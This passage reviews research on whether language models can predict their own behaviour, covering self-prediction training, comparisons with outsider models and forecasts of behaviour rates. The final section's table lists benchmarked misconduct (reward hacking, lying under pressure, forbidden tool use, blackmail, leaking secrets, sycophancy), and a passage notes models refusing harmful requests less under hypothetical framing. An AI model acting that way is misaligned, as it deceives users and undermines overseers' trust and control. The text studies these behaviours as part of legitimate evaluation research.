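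The stock wording of the denials comes from assistant training. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) assembled before chatbot transcripts became common. It occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example conversations used to train the assistant. After training on those conversations, the model spoke of itself as an AI in 31.1% of its answers, up from 1.8%. How often it does so also depends on the chat format. The finished assistant spoke of itself as an AI in 33.8% of its answers, but in 5.2% when the same text arrived without the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak.

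These results concern denials of consciousness rather than choices, so they don't show that the same framings would change whether a model charges for software updates. A 1-billion-parameter model is also a poor guide to a current assistant. Still, the results make the mechanism plausible. A model that usually picks the profitable option might predict a more neutral or more flattering choice because assistants describe themselves that way.

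One test is the generic-subject control, which asks about agents in general instead of the model. Blandfort and Pawar found that when a prompt only described a situation, the average correlation between forecasts and behaviour was 0.04 for questions about the model and 0.16 for questions about agents in general. When the prompt included the exact test items, the averages were 0.24 and 0.28. The gap was larger without the test items, as one would expect if a trained self-description did most harm when the model had little other information, but two pairs of averages cannot establish that. The reverse change adds the model to a question that is not otherwise about it. For example, a prompt by Song and colleagues asks which sentence "you, as a large language model" would be more likely to produce, while other prompts ask which is better English.

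Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it could help separate the effect of the trained self-description from that of the extra demand. Assistant training gives a model practice in answering questions, so if the extra demand is the cause, a prediction prompt should change the assistant's answers less than the base model's. If the self-description is the cause, the prompt should change the assistant's answers more, but only on questions the description covers, such as those about preferences and values. The self-description should not affect predictions of the second letter of a country's name.

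### Answering for some other model

A model may also fully understand a prediction prompt and still not try to work out what it would do itself. It might instead give a sensible opinion about the case, or describe how a typical predictor would behave. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a task where success depends on self-prediction.

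In one of their examples, a model classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to be different for the answer to be "low risk", and the model answers that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. This answer is a self-generated counterfactual explanation, which anyone can check by giving the model the edited case in a new conversation.

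Mayne and colleagues used three artificial datasets, on income, house prices and heart disease, each with 1,600 to 1,936 combinations of two to four features. They recorded each model's decision on every combination, so they knew exactly where its decisions changed and the smallest edit that would change each one. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3.

When asked for any edit that would flip the decision, the models nearly always succeeded, but they often changed far more than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest such edit, the models usually changed too little. On the income cases, the average success rate fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. Across all three sets, the models found the exact smallest edit 14.9% of the time.

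Asking for the smallest edit makes this a severe test. Even a model that estimated its own decision boundary correctly on average, but with a small error each time, would make too small an edit in about half of cases. A success rate of 36.30% therefore suggests that the models tended to underestimate how large an edit they needed, not that they knew nothing about where their decisions changed.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. One was that the models' decisions were unstable, but 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. The other was that the models could not compare the sizes of edits. When asked which of four cases was closest to a given one, o3 was right every time and two DeepSeek reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time, yet all three failed the main task.

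They then read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering. The model compared the sizes of edits correctly, but it often referred to the boundary of some external model that it could not examine. None of the samples addressed whether an edit would change the model's own decision. This is consistent with the model not taking the question to be about itself, but the evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning may leave out part of what determines an answer.

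Mayne and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 70B a six-step plan that told it to consider possible edits, predict its own decision on each and adjust. With the plan, the model did make predictions about itself, but they were often wrong. Its success rate on the house prices rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and its successful edits overshot the boundary by slightly more than before. Misunderstanding the request was therefore not the main obstacle, at least for this model and these cases.

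The instruction still let the model decide how to predict. A more revealing version would ask it to answer each edited case in full, as if the case had appeared in the original task prompt, and then report its answer. If those answers matched its actual decisions, it would mean that the model could reproduce its decisions but did not do so when asked for a prediction. The generic-subject control, which asks about AI agents instead of the model itself, also helps here. A model that is already answering for models in general should give the same reply to both questions. The replies should differ if the model is relying on a trained self-description.

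Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. Training on this task does seem to help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports large improvements after training models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour. Model size may also help. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) larger models more often proposed edits that changed their decisions. That study also found a similar trade-off, in which guiding the models with rationales made their edits smaller but less likely to change the decision.

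Even a model that simulates itself may simulate the wrong situation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that open models refused harmful requests somewhat less often when the wording made the request hypothetical, although most of the framing effects it measured were not significant. A prompt that begins "Suppose you were asked" could have a similar effect. The model would then correctly predict what it would do in a hypothetical case, but the researcher would compare that prediction with what it does in a real one. Researchers could test for this by keeping the hypothetical wording but asking for an answer instead of a prediction.

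### Coherence across framings

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that capable models give related answers when a question changes form. If the answers were unrelated, there would be little need for any of these explanations. They tested whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, could predict its other answers about the same case.

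The study used 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Nine models answered 16 prompts about every case. In three of the prompts, the model had to estimate a probability, such as the chance that the patient had the disease. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

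Smolin and Wilder treat the model's belief about a case as a hidden number z between 0 and 1. For a decision with two options, they assume

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where aⱼ = 1 means that the model says yes to prompt j, such as agreeing to screen the patient, and logit(p) is ln[p/(1 − p)]. The number βⱼ, which must be positive, sets how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Together with αⱼ it fixes the point at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. Smolin and Wilder estimated these numbers on one group of cases. On new cases they inferred z from the probability answers alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

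The most capable models' predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Some decisions were the same problem in different words. A bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness is above one third. A rule to screen at one third, or a statement that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, gives the same cut-off. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet than to screen under the equivalent rule. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model. The weaker models' contradictions were partly systematic, as if they used the same belief each time but converted it into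 decisions differently depending on the wording.

This makes it less likely that rewording alone explains a large change in a capable model's answers under a prediction prompt, but it does not test self-prediction. The prompts are about patients, players and experiments, and the model never has to predict its own answer to another prompt. It is always told to reason first, which is not allowed in many self-prediction studies. A model could also give coherent answers by interpreting the same evidence well each time, without knowing anything about itself.

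Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So if a model reasons afresh before making a prediction and before making a choice, the two can differ even when the prompts are equivalent.

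Their method could extend to self-prediction with a seventeenth prompt that asks what the model would decide in one of the other sixteen. If the prediction followed z closely but switched from no to yes at a different value of z than the decision did, the model would be using the same belief but converting it wrongly. If the prediction barely followed z, it would be coming from somewhere else, such as a trained self-description.

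## What does it show when training closes the gap?

If a model predicts its own behavior badly because it does not know how to handle a prediction prompt, training should improve its predictions. Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that training raised the models' scores considerably. Much of the later work on self-prediction responds to this result. Researchers still disagree about whether the models learned something about themselves or only learned to handle the wording of the prompt.

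### Training a model to predict itself

Binder and colleagues treat privileged access as the mark of introspection. To meet their definition, a model must correctly report a fact that a stronger model trained on the same data does not. "I am GPT-4o" does not qualify, because the model probably learned it in training or read it in its prompt. The definition does not require the model to reach the fact in any particular way.

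Each model trained on 30,000 prediction prompts, with the correct property of its own recorded answer as the target reply and no chain of thought. Training used six datasets and testing used six others, but the properties were the same in both. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its continuations of Wikipedia passages, then be tested on predicting the second character of the next animal in a list. The test therefore shows whether the skill carries over to new material, but not to new kinds of prediction.

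Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the held-out datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

For the comparison with outsiders, they trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of examples.

| Target | Self-prediction | Cross-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
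| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, Llama by 17 points and GPT-4o by 13. GPT-4o was the more capable model, but a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. A shortage of examples is also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The self-advantage was only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5, the weakest model.

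Binder and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning how well the probabilities of a model's predictions match the probabilities of its answers. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If well calibrated, it will predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. Training used only each model's most likely answer, so it gave no direct information about the model's other answers. Even so, Llama's average error on a test of this kind fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after self-prediction training, compared with 21.3 after cross-prediction training.

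In another experiment, they took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts, with no prediction prompts among them. On held-out prompts where GPT-4o's answers changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

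Even after training, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. They also showed no clear improvement on other tests related to self-knowledge, such as coordinating with a copy of themselves. On sycophancy, Llama did learn to predict whether hints or follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, with 74.5% accuracy against a baseline of 50%. But GPT-4o, trained on the same behaviour, predicted Llama with 76.5% accuracy. A model can therefore get much better at predicting itself without gaining any advantage over an outsider.

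### How much of the rephrasing objection survives?

The main objection, that the hypothetical only rephrases the task, becomes harder to answer once training is involved. An untrained model may process the words "Suppose you were asked" in some complicated way that leads to wrong answers, and training may simply teach it to ignore them. Binder and colleagues replied to the objection by citing the poor scores of untrained models, but in that case we would expect poor scores even if the objection is right.

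The reply about properties is stronger, but a trained model may still treat a property question as a two-step question about the world, as the commenter Thane argued. Language models can sometimes answer such questions without writing down the intermediate step. For example, they can name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton", and that wouldn't count as self-knowledge.

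The behaviour-change experiment shows that the predictions do not come only from stored facts about the model's earlier answers. It cannot show whether the model is observing itself or working through the quoted task, because a model that works through the task uses its current weights, so its predictions will follow any change in its behaviour.

The calibration result has the same limitation. If the model in the animal example picks an animal each time and then gives the second letter of its name, it will say "a" in 70% of its replies without representing that probability anywhere. A harder test would ask it to list its three most likely animals, or to state their probabilities, in a single reply. Simulating one answer would not give the model that information.

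The remaining claim is that a trained model does the quoted task internally and reports a property of the result, without consulting any knowledge specifically about itself. Binder and colleagues suggest almost the same mechanism, which they call self-simulation. In their example, the model reads "Near the summits of Mount", arrives at "Fuji" in its middle layers, and extracts the "u" in later ones. They count this as introspection because an outsider with the same data cannot match the model's predictions. The two sides therefore largely agree about what the model may be doing but disagree about whether to call it introspection.

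Self-simulation would also explain the failures on long outputs. A model can compute a one-word answer while it processes a prompt, but it cannot generate a whole film review before it outputs its first word. If it had more general information about itself, such as that it tends to review violent films negatively, it could predict a negative review without generating the text.

The objection does not make the results trivial. A model that ran the task and extracted the property without error would score close to the test-retest ceiling. This ceiling should be high, because the researchers recorded the behaviour at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer. The trained models scored just under 50%, so they either ran the task only some of the time or often made mistakes when extracting the property.

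The comparison with outsiders is also weakened by its prompts, which addressed the outsider as "you" too. GPT-4o read "Suppose you were asked the following" and had to learn to reply with a property of Llama's answer. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome this, and early experiments supported them. But Llama starts with an advantage. If it ignores the hypothetical and does the task, it gets the right answer, and training rewards the habit. GPT-4o gets its own answer that way, so training has to break the habit before it can teach GPT-4o anything about Llama. The plateau at 35.2% shows that more examples of this kind would not have helped much, but not how GPT-4o would have done if asked what Llama would say. A fairer version would name the target in every prompt, even when a model is predicting itself.

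### Two models trained on the same data

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found another self-advantage, in predicting the effect of hints. They added a line such as "Hint: The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and asked how a target model's answer would change without it. To be fully correct, a prediction had to include both whether the answer would change and which letter the target would choose. For each target, they trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to make the prediction. Without training, each model got fewer than one in ten predictions about itself fully correct.

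The table shows the percentage of fully correct replies and a score for the yes-or-no part alone. That score is an F1 average, which gives equal weight to "changes" and "stays the same".

| Target | Forecaster | Fully correct | Changes or not (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 71.3 |

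A model could gain much of this advantage by answering the question as if the hint were not there. The hints named one of the four options at random, so about three quarters of them contradicted the answer Qwen would otherwise have given. Qwen's answer changed on 67% of the questions, so it followed roughly nine in ten of the contradicting hints. Anyone who knows Qwen's answer without the hint can therefore almost always predict whether the hint changed it, by checking whether the two match. Qwen can get that answer by doing the question, but if Llama does the question, it gets only its own answer.

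Llama received a weaker hint, which said that B was the answer to "the previous, unrelated question". Its answer changed on 37% of the questions, or about half of those where the hint contradicted its original answer. To predict Llama, a model also has to judge whether the hint will change its answer. On the yes-or-no part, Llama predicted itself only 2.9 points better than Qwen did, while Qwen predicted itself 16.5 points better than Llama did. One would expect this if the self-advantage came mostly from the target's resemblance to itself.

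The own-answer baseline would test this explanation directly. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough substitute from a closely related experiment with the same two models, in which the correct replies for Qwen and Llama were identical on 53% of questions. An outsider that predicted the other model by describing itself perfectly would have scored about 53%, not far below the 57% to 58% that the trained outsiders reached in the earlier study. Those outsiders seem to have learned little from thousands of examples about how the target differed from themselves.

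Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B 70.3, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, scored 77.0. Li and colleagues conclude that a model explains another well when their internal activations are similar. A similar model did as well as the model itself, as with the near-identical models in the grammar experiments by Song and colleagues, so the lead over Qwen3-8B does not show that Llama-3.1-8B has information no other model could have.

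*Would this change your answer?* repeated the comparison with the same two models on much more varied questions and found no self-advantage. An automated investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, mostly to prompts from real conversations, and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. "Yes" was correct if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. The researchers left out cases in between.

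Each model was trained on 23,944 questions about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. On roughly 1,400 to 1,500 new questions about each model, the other model did as well as the model itself. The trained models approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and only read the conversation. Most of what they learned was therefore probably available to any capable reader.

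The researchers are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. They suggest that self-advantages may be fragile, or that models need more data on such varied questions before private information helps. The forecaster also sees different information in the two experiments. The questions about edits follow the target's actual reply, so an outsider does not have to guess what the target said. In the hint experiment, the forecaster had to work out for itself what the target would answer without the hint.

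Zeng and colleagues tested nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. In the flip-decision task, the model predicts whether an edit to the prompt will change its most common answer. In the flip-rate task, it estimates the probability that an edit will change the answer. In one flip-decision example, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write a function that finds the largest number in a list. Three of five solutions used Python's built-in function for this and two used a loop. When the prompt also asked for helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", all five used a loop. The model had predicted that the edit would make no difference, and its stated reason was that variable names do not require a loop.

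Zeng and colleagues trained three open models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct predictions instead of giving it answers to copy. All three improved overall on datasets they had not seen in training. On the flip-rate task, the researchers also trained models to predict each other and found no consistent self-advantage. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B better than Llama predicted itself, but a self-advantage appeared when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting its own behaviour.

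However, a model's small advantage at predicting itself can be hidden when the other model is a better predictor overall. If Qwen is 10 points better than Llama at this kind of question, and a model gains 4 points when predicting itself, Qwen will still beat Llama at predicting Llama. It is fairer to compare the sum of the two self-prediction scores with the sum of the two cross-prediction scores, because each model's general ability then counts equally on both sides.

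These studies found the largest self-advantages when a correct forecast had to contain all or part of the target's answer. The advantage was usually small or absent when the forecaster only had to say whether something would change the answer. The sycophancy result of Binder and colleagues fits this pattern. Two models can prefer different answers and still be about equally easy to sway, in which case knowing its own answer helps a model little. The GPT-OSS-20B result is an exception. All the comparisons from 2025 and 2026 used small models, so the pattern may not hold for current frontier models.

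### The moving target

Training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes the weights that produce that behaviour. The trained model may therefore behave differently from the original, whose behaviour the training examples recorded. Its predictions can then be right about the original model and wrong about itself, or the reverse.

Binder and colleagues noticed a small shift of this kind and designed their comparison to account for it. They first trained Llama on its original behaviour, then recorded how the trained Llama behaved and used the new record both to train GPT-4o and to score the two models. If anything, this favoured GPT-4o, because Llama had learned from the older record. To check whether training had made Llama's behaviour simpler and easier to predict, they selected prompts so that the answers before and after training were about equally varied, and the results held.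 Li and colleagues instead kept the original model as the target throughout, and they acknowledge that a trained model describing its original version is not explaining itself in the strictest sense.

Blandfort and Pawar, whose main study found that models' self-descriptions are mostly generic, measured how much training changes behaviour. They trained four open models on records of how often each answered yes to various families of questions. They then remeasured each model's tendency to agree and compared its predictions with its behaviour before and after training, across 40 held-out categories. The first two columns of numbers give the size of the change in behaviour and the correlation between the untrained model's predictions and its own behaviour.

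| Model | Change in behaviour | Before training | Trained model's predictions and old behaviour | Trained model's predictions and new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves after training. Gemma's and DeepSeek's behaviour barely changed, so it made little difference whether their predictions were scored against their old or new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but the correlations support that description better for Qwen, whose predictions fitted its old behaviour more closely than its new. Llama's behaviour changed the most, yet its predictions fitted its new behaviour much better than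 its old, even though its training examples described only the old.

Guo and colleagues studied when a model's predictions follow changes in its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on records of its original behaviour while penalising it for changing how it answered ordinary questions. The penalty limited the change in its behaviour but did not fully prevent it. Where the old and new behaviour called for different predictions, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on hint questions, 82% on moral judgments about Reddit posts and 63% on refusals of requests. Without the penalty, behaviour changed more and the predictions fitted the old behaviour better.

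Their explanation is that the training examples have to stay mostly true of the model as it changes. To test this, they rewrote the examples at every step of training so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. Predictions followed the current behaviour when at least 70% of the examples matched it, and accuracy fell sharply at 60% or less. Other factors probably matter too, since an experiment with different learning rates gave some evidence against this explanation. Still, the explanation makes sense if the model can fit the examples in two ways. It can run the task and report the result, which works well as long as the examples mostly match what it would do now. Once they no longer do, it has to learn a separate record of what its earlier version did.

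Guo and colleagues also found direct signs that the model uses some of the same internal processes to choose an answer and to predict its choice. They copied internal activations from one question into another and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its prediction. In the model trained with the penalty, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without it. This is good evidence that the model trained with the penalty processes the quoted question much as it would in the original task prompt, as self-simulation requires.

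Guo and colleagues' most surprising result came from training Qwen on Llama's records instead of its own, while still penalising changes in Qwen's behaviour. Although every training example described Llama, the trained Qwen's predictions fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's. Their accuracy for Qwen was 69%, compared with 88% after training on its own records. Guo and colleagues see the better fit to Qwen's own behaviour as support for privileged access. It also strengthens the worry about addressing an outsider as "you", because a model can go on describing itself when its training examples describe another model. A low cross-prediction score may then partly reflect the model still predicting itself. Binder and colleagues did not penalise changes in behaviour, so the effect may have been weaker in their experiment.

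The shift does not always matter. Zeng and colleagues found that refreshing the training records during training made no significant difference. *Would this change your answer?* reports that, in one trial, a similar penalty kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions.

Scoring self-predictions correctly against a model's current behaviour can still overstate its self-knowledge, because training may make the model behave more like other models. Blandfort and Pawar checked for this on a test of demographic bias in decisions. After Gemma learned to predict its own rates, the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But a forecast based only on the average behaviour of other models also improved, by 0.12. That leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. For the other three models, the remainder was between 0.07 and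 0.14. When Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used, the remainder was essentially zero, so its apparent gain came from its behaviour becoming more typical.

### Predicting an answer and predicting a habit

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the original training on newer models to see whether learning to predict single answers helps a model describe its general tendencies. They used 30,000 examples, each a question about a property of the model's next response to one prompt. The table shows accuracy on held-out categories of behaviour, followed by the correlation between the model's self-reports and its measured rates on tests for behaviours such as sycophancy and demographic bias.

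| Model | Single answers, before → after | General tendencies, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Accuracy on single answers rose in every model, to well above the roughly 40% that a model would get by always giving the most common answer, but self-reports about general tendencies hardly improved. Training on rates sometimes improved self-reports about rates, but it did not consistently help models predict their behaviour on the exact test questions they were shown. The gains tended to be limited to the kinds of question the models had trained on.

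Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it is about to give. Training only has to connect that information to the prediction, which would explain why it works quickly and produces large gains. The rate of a behavior across many situations, by contrast, follows from the weights as a whole, and no single pass through the network needs to represent it. Training could then only teach the model to associate a type of question with a number, which would not help with other types.

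They propose several ways to test this. One is to show a model all the questions behind a rate and ask for the overall figure, then ask about each question separately, average the replies, and compare the two results. Both methods give the model the same information, so if asking separately is more accurate, the model has trouble combining its answers. Another is to have the model write out its answer to each question before predicting the rate, and a third is to train a linear probe to predict the rate from the model's activations.

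## Does a model predict itself better than outsiders can?

Training can teach a model to predict itself, but it also changes the behaviour the model has to predict. Testing models without such training shows how much self-knowledge ordinary training produces. Researchers have run these tests on grammar, single words, moral choices and rates of misconduct, and disagree about whether models predict themselves better than outsiders do. The answer depends largely on who the outsiders are and what they are asked.

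### Many predictors or many targets

A researcher can ask several models to predict one target, or one model to predict several targets. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. In this invented example, Llama and GPT each predict both models, and the numbers are percentages of correct predictions.

| Predictor | Predicting Llama | Predicting GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 60 | 50 |
| GPT | 66 | 64 |

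Two comparisons give conflicting evidence about whether Llama has special knowledge of itself. GPT predicts Llama better than Llama predicts itself (66 to 60), which suggests that it doesn't, but Llama predicts itself better than it predicts GPT (60 to 50), which suggests that it does. The first comparison favours the better forecaster, and the second favours the more predictable model.

With the whole table, a researcher can remove the effects of the predictor's skill and the target's predictability. For each score, they subtract the predictor's average and the target's average, then add the overall average. Llama's score on itself becomes 60 − 55 − 63 + 60 = 2, and GPT's becomes 64 − 65 − 57 + 60 = 2. Each model scores 2 points higher on itself than those two effects would suggest. The calculation does not remove the effect of resemblance, which depends on the pair of models, so a model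 that just answers the quoted question would still get a positive number for itself.

Zeng and colleagues compared different predictors on the same target model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compiled complete tables of how well models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, predicted whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Neither trained nor untrained models consistently predicted their own correctness better than other models did. However, whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, so a predictor with knowledge of the subject can do well without any knowledge of the target.

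### Grammar and near-identical models

Song and colleagues designed their test around resemblance. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ slightly, they measure a model's direct preference as

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. They also ask the model which sentence is better, or whether each one is acceptable, and compare the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". This gives a second number, ΔMeta. For both numbers, the sign shows which sentence the model prefers and the size shows how strongly.

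They then correlate the ΔMeta of one model, A, with the ΔDirect of another, B, across items, for every pair of the 21 models, including each model paired with itself. If the prompted answers carry no information, the correlation should not depend on how similar A and B are. If the answers reflect general knowledge of English, the correlation should rise with similarity. Introspection would raise it above this trend when A and B are the same model.

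The study measures how similar two models are in two ways. The first is a ranking by kinship, from closest to most distant: the model itself, a near-copy trained from different random starting values, the base and assistant versions of one model, other members of the same family, and unrelated models. The second is the correlation between the two models' ΔDirect values, which involves no prompting.

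The grammar items came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs built to test grammar, and from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Song and colleagues used eight different prompts. The correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Once they controlled for similarity between models, a model's answers fitted its own probabilities slightly worse than expected. The coefficients for unrelated models and for other members of the same family were each about 0.05 higher than for the model itself. Introspection would produce the opposite pattern, although this result may only mean that the trend flattens out among very similar models. An analysis of only the largest models gave no sign of introspection either.

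Judging grammar may require an advanced kind of introspection, so Song and colleagues also tested word prediction. They gave the models the beginning of a text and two possible next words, with 1,000 items in each of four sets. In the sets from Wikipedia and recent news, one word was the real continuation, and most models found it easily by either method, so a model's answers could match its probabilities just because both were right. The other two sets contained grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words, where no answer is correct and the models differ more from one another. If models could consult their own preferences, these two sets should have shown it. The result was the same in all four sets.

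The null result is limited by the models and prompts tested. The only near-copies were OLMo 2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had not been through assistant training and so had little practice in answering questions. Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might do better. Many of their prompts are also about English rather than the model, so a model could answer them from what it has learned about grammar, without using its own probabilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such judgments are not reports on the model's own preferences, but weaker evidence about how well models predict themselves when explicitly asked to.

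### Forecasting rates of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar explicitly asked models to predict their own habits instead of single answers. Each of their nine tests has several conditions, such as the subjects of an exam, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across those conditions.

They tested six small and mid-sized models and three they class as frontier models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the frontier models both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

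For each combination of test and entry, they estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect. A measured rate comes from a limited number of runs, so it is partly chance. To estimate the ceiling, they simulated repeated measurements and took the square root of the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.64, for example, gives a ceiling of 0.8. They dropped combinations with a ceiling below about 0.71. The noise ceiling serves a similar purpose to the test-retest ceiling R for single answers.

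The average correlation between the models' forecasts of their own rates and their behaviour was 0.04 when the models saw a description, 0.24 when they saw the exact test items, and 0.19 when they saw their measured rates in other conditions. Even with the items, the typical forecast reached only 27% of its noise ceiling. In the table below, the first three forecasts come from models that saw the exact items, and the fourth uses what other models did in the task.

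| Test | What the model does | Its forecast about itself | Its forecast about AI agents in general | Other models' forecasts about themselves | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Treats demographic groups differently | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| PropensityBench | Uses a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Capability | Answers exam questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
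| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Reward hacking | Picks a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| τ² policy | Breaks an airline's rules for a customer | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| τ² transfer | Hands the customer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| MASK | Lies under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
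| Agentic misalignment | Blackmails, leaks secrets or lets someone die | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Mean | | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking the model about itself. The general question scored slightly higher because of PropensityBench, where models tend to answer first-person questions with flat denials, part of a wider tendency to give flattering answers. Without that test, the two columns both have a simple average of about 0.26. When Blandfort and Pawar reworded the prompts so that only the subject of the question differed, the correlations were 0.37 for questions about the model and 0.38 for questions about agents in general.

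A model often gives different figures for itself and for agents in general, even when the two are equally accurate, and the difference could contain some self-knowledge. If it did, a model that gives itself a higher figure for a behaviour than it gives agents in general should show that behaviour more than other models do. Blandfort and Pawar correlated these two differences in four versions of the prompts and got values between −0.03 and 0.05, none distinguishable from zero.

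Other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a target better than the target's own forecast did, by 0.35 to 0.24. This comparison favours the outsiders, because it averages about ten of them and their individual errors partly cancel. If each of n forecasts has a correlation r with the target's behaviour and a correlation ρ with every other forecast, the correlation for their average is

r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

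Averaging ten forecasts, with r = 0.25 and an assumed ρ of 0.45, gives a correlation of 0.35, so averaging alone could produce the whole lead. In the fairer comparison between single forecasts, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's.

Blandfort and Pawar also identified the target models by name. They asked six models to predict how well each of the six would do in the exam's subjects, without showing them the questions. The average correlation was 0.16 when a model predicted itself and 0.15 when it predicted another. All five other models predicted Llama-3.3-70B better than it predicted itself, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.50, compared with 0.07 for its own predictions.

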